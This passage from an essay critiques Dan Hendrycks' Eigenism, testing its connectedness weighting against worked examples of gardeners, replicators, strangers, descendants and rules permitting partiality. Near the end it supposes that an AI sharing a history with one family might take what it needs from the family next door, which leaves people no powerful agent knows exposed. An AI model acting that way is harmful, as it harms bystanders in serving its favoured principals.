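On the total view, 10,240 newcomers would raise the value of the colony from 50,000 to 101,200. Here they lower it, and further newcomers make little difference. An eigenist replicator would also have less reason to double, because identical copies only split the existing credit among themselves.

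The derivation is sound given its assumptions, but its last step compares the newcomers with the existing members rather than with a life of no value. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* points out that this brings back the problems of the average view. For example, if the settlers were all at −50, adding 10,240 miserable strangers at −40 would raise the total from −50 to about −48.2.

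The post also objects to how splitting treats copies. If someone and their copy are both tortured, the two share the credit for any information that only they carry, so as far as that information goes, torturing both is no worse than torturing one. The saturation view has a similar problem with suffering, but only as experiences of the same type become common.

The bound also comes entirely from how Hendrycks measures connectedness. If each newcomer got full credit for the generic fifth, 10,240 of them would contribute 0.2 × 5 × 10,240 = 10,240, and the sum would grow without limit as more arrived. Hendrycks says that Eigenism does not require penalising redundancy and that better measures may exist. He leaves open whether to count all information or only psychological contents. If all of it counts, the critic argues in the blog post, people have slightly more reason to care about those who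 share their skin colour. Hendrycks answers that race makes a negligible difference, but the critic thinks it should make none.

### Whether eigenists would survive

Hendrycks compares three aims, each summed over everyone and over all future time:

- spreading one's pattern, Σ c
- total well-being, Σ w
- their product, Σ c × w

He describes the first as the implicit aim of anything that maximises fitness in a general sense, and the second as utilitarianism. The third is Eigenism, which he says combines a propagator's ability to survive with the judgement of "a benevolent planner". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) similarly contrasts utilitarians with "accelerationists", who welcome the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines, and recommends Eigenism as a balance between well-being and fitness.

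Hendrycks claims that agents with the third aim can persist under competitive pressure. Free riders outcompete creatures that help everyone, and egoists miss the benefits of trust. Animals that help their relatives avoid both problems, and eigenists would likewise help their "moral relatives", the individuals who carry much of their pattern. The argument is an analogy with biology, and Hendrycks reports no experiment, simulation or historical comparison that tests it.

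The argument gives some reason to think that eigenists would do better than people who help everyone indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence about how they would fare against agents that care only about spreading. Suppose a harsh way of life preserves 99% of a pattern in each generation, with a well-being of 1, and a comfortable one preserves 98%, with a well-being of 4. Connected well-being, summed over all generations, is 100 for the harsh life and 200 for the comfortable one, so an eigenist chooses the comfortable life, while a pure propagator chooses the harsh one. After 100 generations, the propagator still has 37% of its pattern and the eigenist has 13%. Whenever more well-being means less fitness, an agent that values both will sometimes give up fitness, as the spenders did.

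Eigenism doesn't make survival the measure of good. A pattern that spreads through miserable lives has negative value, and winning gives a stranger almost no extra weight. But a pattern's persistence is now part of the aim, whether or not the pattern deserves to persist. A slave-owning society's pattern includes its customs of slavery, and the formula gives extra weight to those who carry them on. Hendrycks himself calls reality "a Darwinian arena of informational selves".

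The choice of pattern also brings back part of the original worry. Hendrycks wants officials to act for the "existing social fabric". In generation 0 that fabric is mostly gardeners, but by generation 14 it could be replicators. He therefore recommends admitting artificial minds only as fast as a community can assimilate them, which protects the gardeners only while they control admission.

### Strangers, descendants and the powerful

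Hendrycks estimates connectedness for a typical person, using evidence such as time spent together and shared projects. The person gets 0.577, a spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and each foreign stranger 0.00000000000063. The person therefore counts for about 900 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together have a connectedness of about 0.005. By these figures, ignoring effects on other people, the person should refuse to give up one unit of well-being even if doing so would give each foreign stranger 100 units.

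Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative. He replies that large policies affect all strangers at once, so it can be rational to accept some inconvenience for a policy that substantially improves millions of lives. His figures don't support this well. Ten million strangers from the person's own culture have a combined connectedness of 0.000075, so each would have to gain nearly 7,700 times as much as the person loses. He has a stronger case against harming strangers, because people benefit from living in a society that condemns cruelty, but that reason depends on the harm cruelty would do to the person who commits it.

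Later generations also count for less, because information degrades each time people pass it on. Hendrycks considers this an advantage, since living people then don't have to sacrifice themselves for hypothetical populations a million years away. He also thinks it helps with the nonidentity problem, because future people matter as continuations of the pattern, whoever they turn out to be.

In Parfit's depletion case, though, the answer depends on how quickly connectedness fades. Suppose the eight generations in a two-century period each gain one unit per person, and every later generation loses a fixed amount per person. If connectedness halves with each generation, depletion is acceptable unless the later loss is more than 255 units per person. If connectedness falls by a tenth with each generation, a loss of 1.4 units per person is enough to rule depletion out.

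Weighting by similarity also fits poorly with the attachments Hendrycks wants to explain. The blog post notes that, under this weighting, a parent should save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child happened to resemble them more. And most parents would say that they help their children for the children's sake, not because the children carry part of them. Hendrycks also relies on shared history, which usually favours one's own child, but a newborn has very little history with anybody.

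Favouritism becomes dangerous when the agent is powerful. Hendrycks hopes that AIs that share a long private history with particular people would protect those people as parts of themselves. Such an AI might defend one family very well and take what it needed from the family next door. He expects other AIs to defend the neighbours, and to distrust any agent that discards weaker partners. Both safeguards depend on a rough balance of power, as cooperation does in Millidge's account. A person whom no powerful agent knows would be nearly as vulnerable to an AI with favourites as to a replicator.

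### A rule that lets everyone be partial

Perhaps partiality and impartiality belong at different levels of moral thinking. Brad Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* distinguishes between impartially applying moral rules, impartially deciding directly what to do, and impartially assessing the rules themselves. A rule that parents should look after their own children requires partial behaviour, but a court can apply it impartially, and there may be impartial reasons to adopt it. Baron's *Impartiality and friendship* (1991) argues that many attacks on impartiality fail because the critics confuse such levels.

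Suppose an hour of a parent's time is worth 10 units to their own child, whom they know well, and 6 to anyone else's. If all parents favour their own children, every child with a parent gets 10. Someone who cared equally about all children would therefore choose a rule that lets parents favour their own, and would add a duty to help orphans, who would otherwise get nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of defence doesn't satisfy "partialists", who hold that some loyalty is admirable in itself and needs no impartial justification.

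The rule "everyone may favour their own" doesn't refer to anyone in particular, so it passes the swap test. But if it has no deeper justification, it only gives different people different aims, as egoism does. In generation 7, each gardener should want the field for a garden and each replicator should want it for replication. The rule doesn't rank either outcome above the other, so the two sides have to bargain or fight.

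If the permission to be partial rests on an impartial principle, the choice of principle matters. A utilitarian who counts preferences would allow whatever forms of partiality satisfy the most preferences. By generation 14 those would be the forms that suit replicators, so the winners would again determine the verdict, this time by determining which forms of partiality are allowed.

Contractualism requires rules that no individual could reasonably reject. It is less sensitive to numbers if it compares complaints one at a time, because a gardener's complaint about losing the garden she planted doesn't weaken when more replicators want the land. Contractualism could let gardeners leave their gardens to their children and let replicators spend their own energy on their descendants, while forbidding either to rob the other. It would still be hard to decide who gets the open field, because each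 gardener and each replicator might have an equally strong complaint about losing it. If numbers broke the tie, the replicators would win the field in generation 7, as they did under the original rule.
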